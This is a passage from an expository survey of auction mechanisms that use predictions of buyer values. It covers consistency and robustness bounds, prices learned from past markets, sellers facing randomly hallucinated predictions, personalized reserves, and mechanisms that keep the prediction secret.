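1. If every other buyer bids exactly her predicted value, the seller offers this buyer her own predicted value.
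2. If any other buyer's bid differs from the prediction, the seller ignores the predictions and offers this buyer the price she would face in the best prediction-free auction.

A buyer can't change which rule applies to her. If all the predictions are right, every buyer pays her full value. If two or more are wrong, every buyer has at least one mispredicted rival, so the prediction-free auction applies to everyone and the seller earns at least 1/λₙ of *F*⁽²⁾.

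If exactly one prediction is wrong, that buyer faces rule 1 and the others face rule 2. The guarantee of the prediction-free auction doesn't hold when only some of the buyers are in it, so with probability 2/(λₙ + 2) the seller skips the check and offers every buyer their predicted value as a price. Otherwise the seller uses the two rules. When the seller skips the check, all the buyers with correct predictions pay their full values, and the sum of all the values but one is at least half of *F*⁽²⁾. This mixture has robustness 1/(λₙ + 2) in every case, or about 0.23 when there are many buyers, compared with 0.41 for a seller who has no predictions and doesn't require consistency.

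Goldberg and colleagues had described a cruder version of this idea. For any list of bids, they built a truthful auction that collects the full sum of those bids if the buyers submit exactly that list, and almost nothing otherwise. They treated it as a curiosity, but suggested choosing between it and an ordinary auction by coin toss.

Lu, Wan and Zhang prove that a truthful auction with a consistency of 1 can't have a robustness above 1/3. Suppose the predicted values of two buyers are 1 and *N*, where *N* is very large. A consistency of 1 requires the seller to offer the second buyer a price of exactly *N* whenever the first bids 1. If the second buyer's value is at least 1 but below *N*, she refuses, and the seller can earn at most 1, from the first buyer. Since *F*⁽²⁾ is 2 in that case, a robustness of *r* requires the seller to offer the first buyer a price of at most 1 with probability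 at least 2*r*.

The seller sets that price without seeing the first buyer's bid, so this buyer receives the same low offers even when she values the copy at thousands. Now suppose both buyers have large random values of the kind Goldberg and colleagues used, and let one unit be the most that any price can earn on average from one of them. The seller earns at most 1 − 2*r* units from the first buyer, because the low offers earn almost nothing, and at most 1 unit from the second. *F*⁽²⁾ averages 4 units, so 4*r* can't exceed 2 − 2*r*, and *r* can't exceed 1/3. Lu, Wan and Zhang leave open where between 0.23 and 0.33 the best robustness lies.

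The auction can also be adapted to sell only ℓ copies. The seller discards all but the ℓ highest bids and charges at least the highest discarded one, and the guarantees still hold with *F*⁽²⁾ limited to ℓ sales. If buyers arrive in random order and the seller must price each copy on the spot, consistency is still 1 but robustness halves to 1/8.84.

As it stands, though, the auction is sensitive to even small errors. If the seller predicts all five values in the example 1 per cent too high, every buyer refuses to pay their predicted value, every check fails, and the guarantee drops from 26 to 4.7.

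To repair this, the seller picks a confidence level γ and treats a prediction as right if the bid is within a factor of γ of it. The seller then replaces each predicted value with a price from a range that starts at the prediction divided by γ. If γ is 1.25, the seller can simply post 80 per cent of each prediction. In the example, with every prediction 1 per cent too high, the seller now earns 21, which is more than any uniform price could earn. In general, this version earns at least 64 per cent of the sum of the values if no prediction is off by more than a factor of 1.25, and otherwise at least about 18 per cent of *F*⁽²⁾.

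For a larger γ, the seller draws the price at random from several levels. With γ = 2, the levels are the prediction and half the prediction, and the two guarantees are 25 per cent of the sum and just under 10 per cent of *F*⁽²⁾. The guaranteed share of the sum shrinks only logarithmically as γ grows.

### A single predicted price

Predicting every buyer's value takes a lot of information, particularly when the buyers are new or anonymous. Prasad and colleagues assume the seller has only a prediction of the best uniform price. In one of their examples, the first buyer values a copy at 1, and each of the others values it at 1 or slightly more, depending on a coin toss. With five buyers and a higher value of 1.2, charging 1 earns 5 and charging 1.2 earns at most 4.8. The best price is always 1, even though the other buyers' values can't be predicted.

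With probability α, the seller offers everyone the predicted price, and otherwise runs the best prediction-free auction. The combined auction has consistency α, measured against *F*, and robustness (1 − α)/λₙ, measured against *F*⁽²⁾. If the seller replaces the prediction-free auction with an easier one that guarantees 1/4, robustness is (1 − α)/4.

No cleverer use of the prediction can do better. Prasad and colleagues prove that every truthful auction with consistency *c* and robustness *r* satisfies

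$$c+\lambda_n r\le 1,$$

and the simple mixture reaches this limit for every α. The result covers auctions that stay truthful however the seller's random draws turn out. Whether auctions that are truthful only on average could do better is an open question.

The proof treats the seller's revenue as a limited budget. It again uses buyers whose values exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*, from whom no auction can collect more than *n* on average. The predicted price, *H*, is very large. The proof compares two kinds of market in which the seller must use the same set of random prices.

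- **All the values are below *H*/*n*.** The prediction is far too high, and the seller must still earn *r* times *F*⁽²⁾. Since *F*⁽²⁾ averages *n*λₙ for these buyers, this uses up *n*λₙ*r* of the budget.
- **One buyer's value is *H* and the others are below *H*/*n*.** A price low enough to attract a second buyer earns at most *n* × *H*/*n* = *H*, so the prediction is right, and the seller must earn *cH*. Each buyer's value reaches *H* with probability 1/*H*, so this uses up *c* for each buyer, or *nc* altogether.

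The two amounts add up to at most *n*, and dividing by *n* gives the limit. Their sum is bounded because a buyer's price doesn't depend on her own bid. When all her rivals bid low, she gets the same random offer whether she values the copy at *H* or at 2.

A predicted price gives weaker guarantees than a predicted list of values because it doesn't identify which buyer will pay that price. With a consistency of 1, a predicted price leaves a robustness of 0, whereas a list of values still allows 1/(λₙ + 2). Suppose there are five buyers and the predicted price is 100. If one buyer values a copy at 100 and the other four at 1, the prediction is right, but to be sure of earning the full 100, the seller must offer that price to any buyer whose four rivals all bid 1. If all five buyers value a copy at 1, the seller offers each of them that price, they all refuse, and the seller earns nothing.

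Now suppose the seller has a list of predicted values, 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the first is wrong because that buyer also values the copy at 1. A seller who charges each buyer her predicted value loses one sale and still collects 4 from the others. A list also lets the seller charge different prices, and so aim for 26 instead of 20 in the earlier example. But a list is much harder to get right. If the first buyer's value in that example turns out to be 7 or 15 instead of 10, the list is wrong, but a predicted price of 4 is still correct.

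### Paying for tolerance of overestimates

The simple mixture performs badly when the predicted price is slightly too high. Prasad and colleagues show that every auction that reaches the limit above has this problem. None of them guarantees a fixed share of *F* for all overestimates up to some size, however small. To get such a guarantee, the seller has to give up some consistency or robustness.

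They measure an overestimate by the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and the best price, *s*, and write ρ(*s*) for the share of *F* that the seller promises at that error. The proof adds a third kind of market, in which one buyer's value is high but still below *H*, so that a predicted price of *H* is too high by a known ratio. All three demands come out of one budget:

$$c+\lambda_n r+\int_0^\infty \rho(s)\,ds\le 1.$$

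Guaranteeing 30 per cent of *F* for every overestimate up to a factor of 2 uses 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21, of the budget. Underestimates need no extra budget. If the predicted price is too low by a factor of η, the seller still earns at least *c*/η of *F*, because every buyer who would have bought at the best price also buys at the lower one.

Random discounts also reach this limit. With probability λₙ*r* the seller runs the prediction-free auction, and otherwise posts the predicted price multiplied by a random number *Z* between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is a uniform *Z*. With no robustness requirement, the seller then earns at least 1/(2η) of *F*, whether the prediction is too high or too low, and no truthful auction can improve the factor of ½.

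Large discounts lose revenue when the prediction is good, so a more confident seller can make values of *Z* near 1 more likely. If *Z* is below *z* with probability *z*⁴, the average discount is 20 per cent. This table applies that rule to the buyers who value a copy at 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4. In the last two columns, the seller uses the prediction half the time and otherwise runs the best prediction-free auction, for which the table uses the guaranteed revenue of 8.8.

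| Predicted price | Always post it | Post it half the time | Post it with a random discount half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 19.5 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The discount lowers revenue by 2 when the prediction is right and raises it by 5.4 when the prediction is 2.5 per cent too high. At a predicted price of 8, the discount earns slightly less than no discount, because the first buyer would have paid the full 8.

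The budget also limits how slowly a promise can fall as the error η grows. It rules out a share of *F* proportional to 1/(1 + ln η), whose integral is infinite, but allows one proportional to 1/(1 + ln η)². If the seller gives up robustness entirely, this second promise can start at half of *F* and still be about 0.8 per cent of *F* when the predicted price is 1,000 times too high.

### Learning the price from past markets

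A seller who has run similar sales before can get a price from the old bids. Prasad and colleagues suppose that each past market had *n* buyers with values between 0 and *H*, and that past and future markets come at random from the same unknown distribution. The seller picks the price that would have earned the most in total across the past markets. To come within ε*nH* of the average revenue of the best fixed price, with probability at least 1 − δ, the seller needs a number of past markets proportional to

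$$\frac{\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The allowed shortfall of ε*nH* amounts to ε*H* per buyer. Halving ε takes four times as many past markets, but doubling the number of buyers adds only a fixed amount to the top of the fraction. A list of values would need a separate prediction for each buyer. (Sellers of several different items can learn from past bids as well, but they have more to learn than one price.)

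The price that is best on average may not be the best price for a particular market. Suppose half the markets have the usual five buyers, with values of 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the other half have five buyers who all value the copy at 8. A fixed price of 8 earns 8 in the first kind of market and 40 in the second, an average of 24, while a fixed price of 4 earns 20 in both. A seller who knew the best price for each market would average 30. Consistency of α guarantees a share of that 30, but only when the prediction is right for each market. With a learned price, the seller can count on a share of the 24, plus whatever the prediction-free auction adds.

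Public information about each market can close some of the gap. If the seller can see beforehand that a market is one of the richer ones, a rule that maps such features to prices could charge 8 there and 4 elsewhere. The number of past markets needed to learn such a rule grows in proportion to the complexity of the rules the seller considers, multiplied by log *n*. Finding the best single price from old bids is computationally easy, but finding the best rule in a rich set can be hard.

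## One buyer and a prediction that is sometimes unrelated to the truth

The guarantees in the last two sections hold even if an adversary chooses the predictions. Prediction errors are usually less adversarial. A model may confuse two customers, or have no data on a buyer and output a value typical of other customers. The prediction then looks plausible but is unrelated to the buyer's true value. If the seller knows how often this happens and has a prior for her value, the seller can calculate the price with the highest average revenue.

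In the October 2026 version of *Randomly Wrong Signals*, Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki carry out this calculation. The buyer's value *v* is drawn from a known prior *F*. With probability 1 − γ the prediction *s* equals *v*, and with probability γ it is a hallucination, meaning an independent draw from the same prior. (Here γ is a probability, not the discount factor or confidence level of earlier sections, and a larger γ means a worse predictor.) The seller knows γ but not whether the prediction is a hallucination, and tells the buyer the prediction. The seller could earn more by keeping it secret, even close to the buyer's full value on average, but the buyer would have no way to check how the seller had used it.

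### A lump of probability at the prediction

Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, γ is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.4. The figure 0.4 gives no hint about its own accuracy, because accurate and hallucinated predictions both follow the prior. So the seller still believes with probability 0.2 that the value is exactly 0.4, and spreads the other 0.8 evenly between 0 and 1. In general, the probability that the value is at most *v* becomes

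$$F_s(v)=\begin{cases}\gamma F(v) & \text{if } v<s,\\ \gamma F(v)+(1-\gamma) & \text{if } v\ge s.\end{cases}$$

The jump of 1 − γ at *s* is called a point mass. If hallucinations came from a different distribution, with density *g* where the prior has density *f*, the seller would replace γ with γ*g*(*s*)/(γ*g*(*s*) + (1 − γ)*f*(*s*)) and otherwise proceed in the same way. For example, if hallucinations are often close to 50, a prediction of 50 is less reliable.

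An accurate prediction means a certain sale at any price up to *s* and no sale above it. The expected revenue from a price *p* is therefore

$$R_s(p)=\begin{cases}p\,(1-\gamma F(p)) & \text{if } p\le s,\\ \gamma\,p\,(1-F(p)) & \text{if } p>s.\end{cases}$$

### Where the usual formula goes wrong

The best price for a single buyer is normally the lowest value at which Myerson's virtual value, an adjusted version of the buyer's value, reaches zero. For a uniform prior, this price is ½.

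If the seller applies the formula to the new beliefs, the adjusted value is 2*v* − 1/γ below the prediction and 2*v* − 1 above it. With γ = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.4, the adjusted value is negative below 0.4 and between 0.4 and 0.5, so the formula gives a price of 0.5. That price earns 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 on average, while a price of 0.4 earns 0.4 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.272.

The mistake can be much larger. Lobel and colleagues consider a prediction just below ½ that is almost certainly accurate. If the prediction is 0.49 and γ is 0.01, the formula still sets the price at 0.5, which earns 0.0025, while a price of 0.49 earns almost 0.49.

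The formula compares the gain from a slightly higher price with the loss of the few buyers who would pay the old price but not the new one. Calculating that loss requires the density of buyers at the old price. The distribution has a point mass at *s* instead of a density, so the formula leaves out the one price at which a tiny increase loses most of the sales.

*Optimal auction with a general distribution* (Monteiro and Svaiter, 2010) extends the virtual value to all distributions, including those that give a single value positive probability. Its method generally requires solving infinitely many optimisation problems. Lobel and colleagues show that it becomes much simpler here if the prior is regular, meaning that its virtual value never falls as the buyer's value rises. Uniform, exponential and normal distributions are all regular. With a regular prior, the corrected virtual value has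 three parts.

- Below the prediction it is *v* − (1/γ − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*), with any falling stretches levelled out.
- From the prediction up to some threshold *T* it is constant, and equals the prior's adjusted value at *T*.
- Above *T* it is the prior's adjusted value.

The constant equals the revenue the seller would lose by raising the price from *s* to *T*, divided by the resulting drop in the probability of a sale. When the prediction is 0.4, *T* is about 0.61 and the constant is about 0.22. The corrected value jumps from negative to positive at 0.4, so 0.4 is the best price.

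### Ignore, follow or cap

For the uniform prior with γ = 0.8, the revenue formula gives the best price for every prediction. A price above the prediction can sell only if the prediction is a hallucination. The best such price is 0.5, which earns γ/4 = 0.2. A price *p* at or below the prediction earns *p*(1 − 0.8*p*), which rises to 0.3125 at *p* = 0.625 and then falls.

Posting the prediction *s* as the price earns *s*(1 − 0.8*s*). At *s* = 0.25 this is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as a price of 0.5 earns. The best rule is therefore to post 0.5 when the prediction is below 0.25, the prediction itself when it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and 0.625 when it is higher. The table shows average revenue for each choice.

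| Prediction | Post 0.5 | Post the prediction | Post 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.188 |
| 0.625 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.313 |

When the prediction is 0.1, selling at that price would earn only 0.1 even if the prediction were correct. The seller therefore gives up that sale and charges a price that earns more if the prediction is wrong. As a result, a buyer with a predicted value of 0.2 faces a price of 0.5, while one with a predicted value of 0.3 faces a price of 0.3.

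A high prediction raises the price above 0.5, but to no more than 0.625. If the prediction is accurate, the buyer is certain to accept 0.625, so raising the price is less risky than it would be without a prediction. A price of 0.8 or 1 would lose too many sales to buyers whose predictions are hallucinations.

Averaged over all predictions, this rule earns about 0.270, compared with 0.25 for ignoring the predictions and 0.233 for always posting them. A seller who could tell which predictions were accurate would earn 0.3. A predictor that is wrong four times out of five can therefore raise revenue by 8 per cent, but trusting it completely lowers revenue by 7 per cent. With a uniform prior the cap is 1/(2γ), so it disappears once γ is ½ or less, and the seller follows every prediction that is not too low.

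Under some priors, there is a fourth range at the top, where the seller follows the prediction again. Suppose the prior's density falls linearly from 2 at a value of 0 to 0 at a value of 1, and γ is 0.77. The seller posts 0.33 for predictions below about 0.14, follows them up to 0.56, posts 0.56 until 0.88 and follows them above that. When the prediction is 1, the capped price of 0.56 sells 38 per cent of the time and earns 0.21 on average. A price of 1 sells only when the prediction is accurate, 23 per cent of the time, but earns 0.23. The capped price earns less because high values are rare under this prior, so lowering the price adds few sales.

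Lobel and colleagues prove that there are at most four ranges when the logarithm of the prior's density is concave, as it is for uniform, normal and exponential priors. Without that condition there can be more, even if the prior is regular. One of their examples, a regular mixture of two single-peaked distributions, has five.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

The seller in this model posts one price for each prediction and never needs a lottery. Caragiannis and Kalantzis randomise because they want to guarantee a share of the highest value for every combination of prediction and value. Here, a hallucination is unrelated to both the buyer's value and the seller's price, so the seller can calculate the odds and choose the price with the highest average revenue.

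The drawback is that some buyers never pay anything. In the uniform example the price is never below 0.25, so the seller earns nothing from a buyer who values the item at 0.2, whatever the prediction. The rule's robustness, measured against the buyer's value, is therefore 0. This might matter more to someone selling a single house than to a seller with thousands of customers.

The average also depends on the errors being unrelated to the value. If the predictor instead overestimated every buyer's value by 0.05, nobody with a value between 0.25 and 0.57 would accept the price in the uniform example. Lobel and colleagues relax the model in one way, by letting hallucinations be more common for buyers with unusual values, about whom a predictor has less data. The seller still ignores, follows or caps each prediction, but the cap now varies with the prediction, and the price may switch back and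 forth between following the prediction and capping it.

### Predictions that are slightly off

So far, an accurate prediction has equaled the buyer's value exactly. In the full model, it equals the value plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Without hallucinations, the seller would only need to adjust the price smoothly, setting it somewhat above a low prediction and somewhat below a high one. With hallucinations, a seller who uses the rule above posts the prediction itself as the price over a wide range of predictions. The buyer then refuses whenever the error is positive, which happens half the time, however small σ is.

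Suppose the prior is uniform and γ is 0.3. The seller follows every prediction above about 0.08 and earns 0.40 on average when accurate predictions are exact. With the slightest measurement error, the same rule earns only about 0.23, which is less than the 0.25 from ignoring predictions altogether. Lobel and colleagues prove that, as σ shrinks to zero, the loss against the best rule for noisy predictions stays at or above

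$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\int_{\text{follow}} v\,f(v)\,dv,$$

where the integral covers the predictions that the seller follows. In the example this is 0.17.

The remedy is the discount from the first section in another form. Wherever the rule says to post the prediction, the seller subtracts a buffer of

$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt{2\log(b/\sigma)},$$

where *b* is the highest possible value and the logarithm is natural. The other prices stay as they are, because they do not move with small changes in the prediction. If σ is 0.01 and *b* is 1, the buffer is 0.03, or about three standard deviations. The error exceeds it only about once in 800 accurate predictions, and average revenue in the example recovers to about 0.38. If σ falls to 0.001, the buffer grows to 3.7 standard deviations, so overshooting becomes rarer still, but it now takes less than 0.004 off the price.

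The formal guarantee is weaker than this suggests. It limits the shortfall against the best noisy rule to (2 + 11*b*f̄)τ, where f̄ is the prior's highest density. For the uniform prior this is 13τ, which at σ = 0.01 is 0.39, or nearly all the revenue, so the guarantee is useful only when the noise is very small. For larger errors, numerical tests give better evidence. With γ = 0.3 and three different priors, a rule with a buffer chosen to suit the prior and the noise level came within 10 to 15 per cent of the best possible revenue.

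### When the seller does not know how often the predictor fails

A seller with a new predictor may not know γ. Lobel and colleagues suggest choosing a price that keeps regret small, where regret is the gap between what a seller who knew γ would earn with the same prediction and what the chosen price earns. They return to exact predictions and look for the price that minimizes the largest regret over all γ from 0 to 1.

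The largest regret always occurs at one of the extremes, where the prediction is either certainly accurate or certainly a hallucination. If it is accurate, a price *p* below the prediction loses *s* − *p*. If it is a hallucination, *p* loses the difference between the monopoly revenue and its own revenue under the prior. For high predictions, the best compromise makes the two losses equal. With a uniform prior this means

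$$s-p=\tfrac14-p(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\sqrt{s-\tfrac14}.$$

For a prediction of 0.8 the price is 0.74, and the seller's regret is 0.058 at both extremes. The seller posts 0.5 for predictions up to 0.134, posts the prediction itself from there up to 0.5, and uses the square-root formula above that. The cap now rises with the prediction, but the seller doesn't return to following even the highest predictions, since they may still be certain to be hallucinations.

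The seller starts to follow predictions at 0.134, the same point as a seller who knows that γ is ½. The two points also coincide for other priors with log-concave densities. In the numerical comparison, the rule designed for γ = ½ kept regret fairly low for every true γ, so a seller could assume that γ is ½. Tang and colleagues instead treat unknown reliability with consistency and robustness, and for a disclosed prediction they get a frontier on which the two fractions add up to 1.

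### Personal reserves for several bidders

The corrected adjusted value also gives the best auction for several buyers with disclosed predictions. As in Myerson's auction, the buyer with the highest adjusted value wins if that value isn't negative, and she pays the lowest bid that would still have won. This auction can be hard to explain to bidders because the price depends on everyone's predictions, so Lobel and colleagues look for a second-price auction with a personal reserve for each bidder that earns nearly as much.

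*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares two ways such an auction can apply its reserves. An eager auction, such as Xu and Lu's, discards every bid below its reserve and sells to the highest remaining bidder. A lazy auction considers only the highest bidder and keeps the item if she bids below her reserve. Suppose the bids are 7, 5 and 3. With reserves of 8, 1 and 2, the lazy auction sells nothing and the eager one sells for 3. With reserves of 2, 6 and 1, the lazy auction earns 5 and the eager one earns 3, because it discards the bid of 5.

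If bidders' values are independent, the best eager reserves earn at least as much on average as the best lazy ones. *Randomly Wrong Signals* cites this result as if it held for any reserves. The second set of reserves is a counterexample, but the eager format is still a sensible choice.

Reserves can also reduce revenue when they apply to only some of the bidders. In the first section, a reserve of ½ for two buyers with uniform values raised average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. A reserve of ½ for just one of them lowers it from 1/3 to 0.29, because the other buyer gets the item for free whenever the first bids below the reserve. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of identical bidders whose prior is regular, so a seller who tests eager reserves on part of the bidders may wrongly conclude that they don't work.

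Lobel and colleagues find that when hallucinations are rare, using the predictions as reserves often earns more than giving each bidder the reserve that would be the best price if she were the only buyer. This is probably because a refusal loses less revenue when another bidder might buy. In the uniform example with γ = 0.8, the best price for a single buyer with a prediction of 0.9 is 0.625. If a second bidder would certainly pay 0.5 after a refusal, the best price for the first rises to 0.875.

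The solution is to lift the cap for the bidders with the *k* highest predictions. Each of these bidders gets a reserve equal to the larger of her prediction and her single-buyer price, and everyone else keeps the single-buyer price. When two bidders' values are drawn from the same regular prior, lifting the cap for only the higher prediction earns at least as much on average as using both predictions as reserves, for every pair of predictions.

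The experiments simulate two bidders and measure each auction's revenue as a share of what the best auction with disclosed predictions would earn. The priors are a beta distribution concentrated near its upper limit and three lognormal distributions, which have long tails of rare, very high values. For each γ, the seller uses whichever *k* earns the most. The baseline is a hybrid that uses the better of two simple auctions, one that ignores the predictions and one that uses them as reserve prices.

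The auction with the lifted cap typically earns at least 97 per cent of the optimum. The hybrid does almost as well with the beta prior. With the longest-tailed lognormal prior, the hybrid's share falls to about 82 per cent when hallucinations are fairly common, and lifting the cap raises revenue by 15 to 20 per cent. The gain over always using the predictions as reserves must be at least as large, because the hybrid never earns less than that approach. Long tails matter because a hallucination can then be very large, and a reserve set at that level shuts the bidder out, but an accurate prediction of the same size is very valuable.

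Measurement error affects these auctions as it does the single price. Without a buffer, the worst results over all γ are between 82 and 84 per cent of the optimum for the beta prior and between 56 and 70 per cent for the longest-tailed lognormal. These results don't improve as the error shrinks. With a buffer, the auction earns at least 90 per cent of the optimum in every case, and more than 97 per cent for the lognormal prior. Lobel and colleagues chose the buffer for each prior and noise level by trying 21 sizes and keeping the one that did best on average, so a seller who has to fix it in advance can expect to earn somewhat less.

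## One buyer and a prediction the seller keeps secret

So far the seller has told the buyer the prediction or posted a price that reveals it. Keeping it secret can raise revenue because the buyer's payment can then depend on something she has to guess. The idea comes from auctions in which each bidder has to guess her rival's value.

### Betting on a rival's value

Suppose two bidders want a painting. The first values it at either 10 or 16, and the second at either 3 or 6, so the first should always get it. The two values tend to go together. The second bidder's value is 3 with probability 2/3 when the first's is 10, but with probability only 1/3 when the first's is 16. A seller who charges 10 leaves the first bidder a gain of 6 whenever her value is 16.

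The seller can instead charge her 16 if she reports 16. If she reports 10, she pays 4 when her rival reports 3 and 22 when her rival reports 6. A bidder who values the painting at 10 then expects to pay (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 22) = 10. A bidder who values it at 16 expects to pay 16 whichever value she reports, because she is more likely to face the payment of 22. On average, the seller collects the bidder's whole value. The rival has no reason to lie because she never wins or pays anything.

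In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) characterise the auctions in which a seller can extract the full surplus. The seller needs to offer each type of buyer a bet that is fair to that type and too expensive for all the others. No such bet exists if the type's beliefs are an average of the other types' beliefs, because the bet would then cost her the average of what it costs them. Most sets of beliefs avoid this problem if there are at least as many outcomes to bet on as types. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call the result a puzzle because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it.

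### Betting on the prediction

In an appendix to *Randomly Wrong Signals*, Lobel and colleagues replace the rival buyer with a prediction the seller keeps secret. The single buyer values the item at 1 or 2. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the prediction is a hallucination 80 per cent of the time. The prediction is then 1 with probability 0.6 if her value is 1, and 0.4 if her value is 2. She always gets the item, and her payment depends on the value she reports and the prediction.

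| Reported value | Prediction is 1 | Prediction is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer receives 3 | buyer pays 7 |
| 2 | buyer pays 8 | buyer receives 2 |

A buyer with a value of 1 pays 1 on average if she is honest and 4 if she reports 2. A buyer with a value of 2 pays 2 on average if she is honest and 3 if she reports 1. The seller earns 1.5 on average, minus a tiny discount that makes the buyer strictly willing to take part. The seller could earn at most 1.1 after disclosing the prediction and at most 1 without any prediction.

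The amounts the buyer may pay or receive grow as the predictor gets worse. If 98 per cent of predictions are hallucinations, the two types' beliefs differ by only 0.02, and the same design has the buyer pay as much as 53 or receive as much as 48, although the item is worth at most 2.

A buyer in these examples breaks even only on average. One who values the item at 1 pays 7 four times out of ten, whereas the mechanisms in earlier sections never leave an honest buyer worse off. She may refuse to take part if she is cautious or doesn't have 7 to spend, and Lopomo and colleagues list risk aversion, limited liability and budget constraints among the known reasons why full extraction fails. She also has to know the odds. Lopomo and colleagues show that full extraction can still work with a little uncertainty about buyers' beliefs but not with a lot, and that the seller may then do best with a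 single fixed payment.

The buyer must also trust the seller. A seller who hears a report of 1 would rather claim that the prediction was 2 and collect 7 instead of paying 3. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer gains nothing by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder can detect. In the supplement, they prove that no credible auction can extract everything from two bidders whose values are related as in the painting example. If the first bidder's payment depended on her rival's report, the seller would always claim that the rival had made whichever report brought in more. Her payment therefore can't depend on her rival's report. It can't depend on her own value either, because she would always choose the cheaper report. She won't pay more than 10 when her value is 10, so she keeps at least 6 when it is 16.

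### A buyer who knows whether the prediction is accurate

Tang and colleagues study a seller who knows the prior but not how often the predictor hallucinates. An accurate prediction again equals the buyer's value. The buyer doesn't see the prediction, but she knows whether it is accurate or a hallucination.

Consistency, *C*, again uses the buyer's value as the benchmark. Robustness, *R*, is now the share of the monopoly revenue that the seller earns on average when the prediction is a hallucination. This guarantee is weaker than one that covers every wrong prediction.

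If the prediction is disclosed, the seller can achieve any pair of guarantees with *C* + *R* ≤ 1 by randomly posting either the prediction or the monopoly price.

Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The seller sets the price equal to the prediction but reveals the price only after the buyer decides whether to buy.

- **If the prediction is accurate,** she knows that the price equals her value. She is willing to buy and pays her full value, so *C* = 1.
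- **If the prediction is a hallucination,** she expects a price of ½ on average and buys if her value is at least ½. The seller earns ½ × ½ = ¼ on average, which is the monopoly revenue, so *R* = 1.

The seller gets the best possible result in each case without knowing which case it is. If 80 per cent of predictions are hallucinations, average revenue is 0.3, while the best price rule for a disclosed prediction earns 0.270. However, the buyer can lose on a particular purchase. If she values the item at 0.6 and the prediction is a hallucination of 0.9, she pays 0.9.

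The example works because the mean of the prior equals the monopoly price. Tang and colleagues prove that *C* = *R* = 1 is possible whenever the mean is no higher than the monopoly price. For example, if the buyer's value is the square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/3 and the monopoly price is 4/9. The seller adds the difference, 1/9, to the prediction to get a hidden price that averages 4/9. A buyer who agrees to buy may then guess the prediction, and a correct guess removes the extra 1/9. Only a buyer whose value was predicted accurately can count on guessing correctly.

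If the mean is higher than the monopoly price, the seller can set the hidden price at a fraction of the prediction. Suppose the value is uniform between 1 and 2, so the mean is 1.5 and the monopoly price is 1. A hidden price of two thirds of the prediction averages 1, which keeps *R* at 1 but reduces *C* to 2/3. If the prior has an infinite mean and a finite monopoly price, *C* and *R* can both be made arbitrarily close to 1, but the mechanism sometimes pays the buyer and doesn't give her the item.

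### The exact frontier

A high mean causes trouble because a buyer whose prediction is accurate can act as if it were a hallucination. If the seller earns a share *C* of her value when the prediction is accurate, she keeps 1 − *C* of it, and pretending must not bring her more. This limits how generous the seller can be to buyers whose predictions really are hallucinations. Such a buyer, with value *v*, gets the same treatment as a pretender whose value equals the prediction *s*, but the item is worth up to *v* − *s* more to her when *v* is above *s*. Averaging over the predictions she might face, her expected gain *u*(*v*) must satisfy

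$$u(v)\le (1-C)\,\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-s,0)\big].$$

With the uniform prior between 0 and 1 and *C* = 1, the limit on a buyer's gain is *v*²/2. A price of ½ gives a buyer with a value of 0.8 a gain of 0.3, just under her limit of 0.32. With the prior between 1 and 2, a price of 1 gives a buyer with a value of 2 a gain of 1, but her limit is ½ when *C* = 1. Her limit rises to 1 when *C* falls to 2/3.

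Tang and colleagues show that the seller can achieve any revenue that respects this limit, and then look for the prior that makes the limit hurt most. In the worst priors, the lowest possible value is also the monopoly price, and as the price rises above it revenue falls in a straight line to zero. The slope of that line, β, is the only thing left to choose, and the most damaging slope gives the frontier:

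$$R^*(C)=\inf_{\beta>0}\left[(1+\beta)-C(\beta+\beta^2)\ln\left(1+\frac1\beta\right)\right].$$

For every prior, some mechanism with consistency *C* has a robustness of at least *R*\*(*C*), and no higher number holds for all priors.

| Consistency | Robustness, prediction disclosed | Robustness, prediction secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.822 | 0.178 | 0.822 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

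Secrecy raises the best equal guarantee from 0.5 to about 0.822. Raising consistency from 0.9 to 1 costs a quarter of the monopoly revenue.

### Guessing for a discount

A simple mechanism reaches the end of the frontier, where *C* = 1 and *R* = 0.5.

1. The seller uses the prior to find the best price that is no lower than the prediction, and keeps it hidden.
2. The buyer guesses the prediction.
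3. If she is right, the price drops to the prediction. If she is wrong, the price from step 1 stands.
4. The seller reveals the price, and she decides whether to buy.

If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.3 leads to a hidden price of 0.5, and a prediction of 0.8 leads to a hidden price of 0.8. A buyer who values the item at 0.3 and knows that the prediction is accurate guesses 0.3 and pays 0.3. She can't gain from a wrong guess, because the price would then be at least her value.

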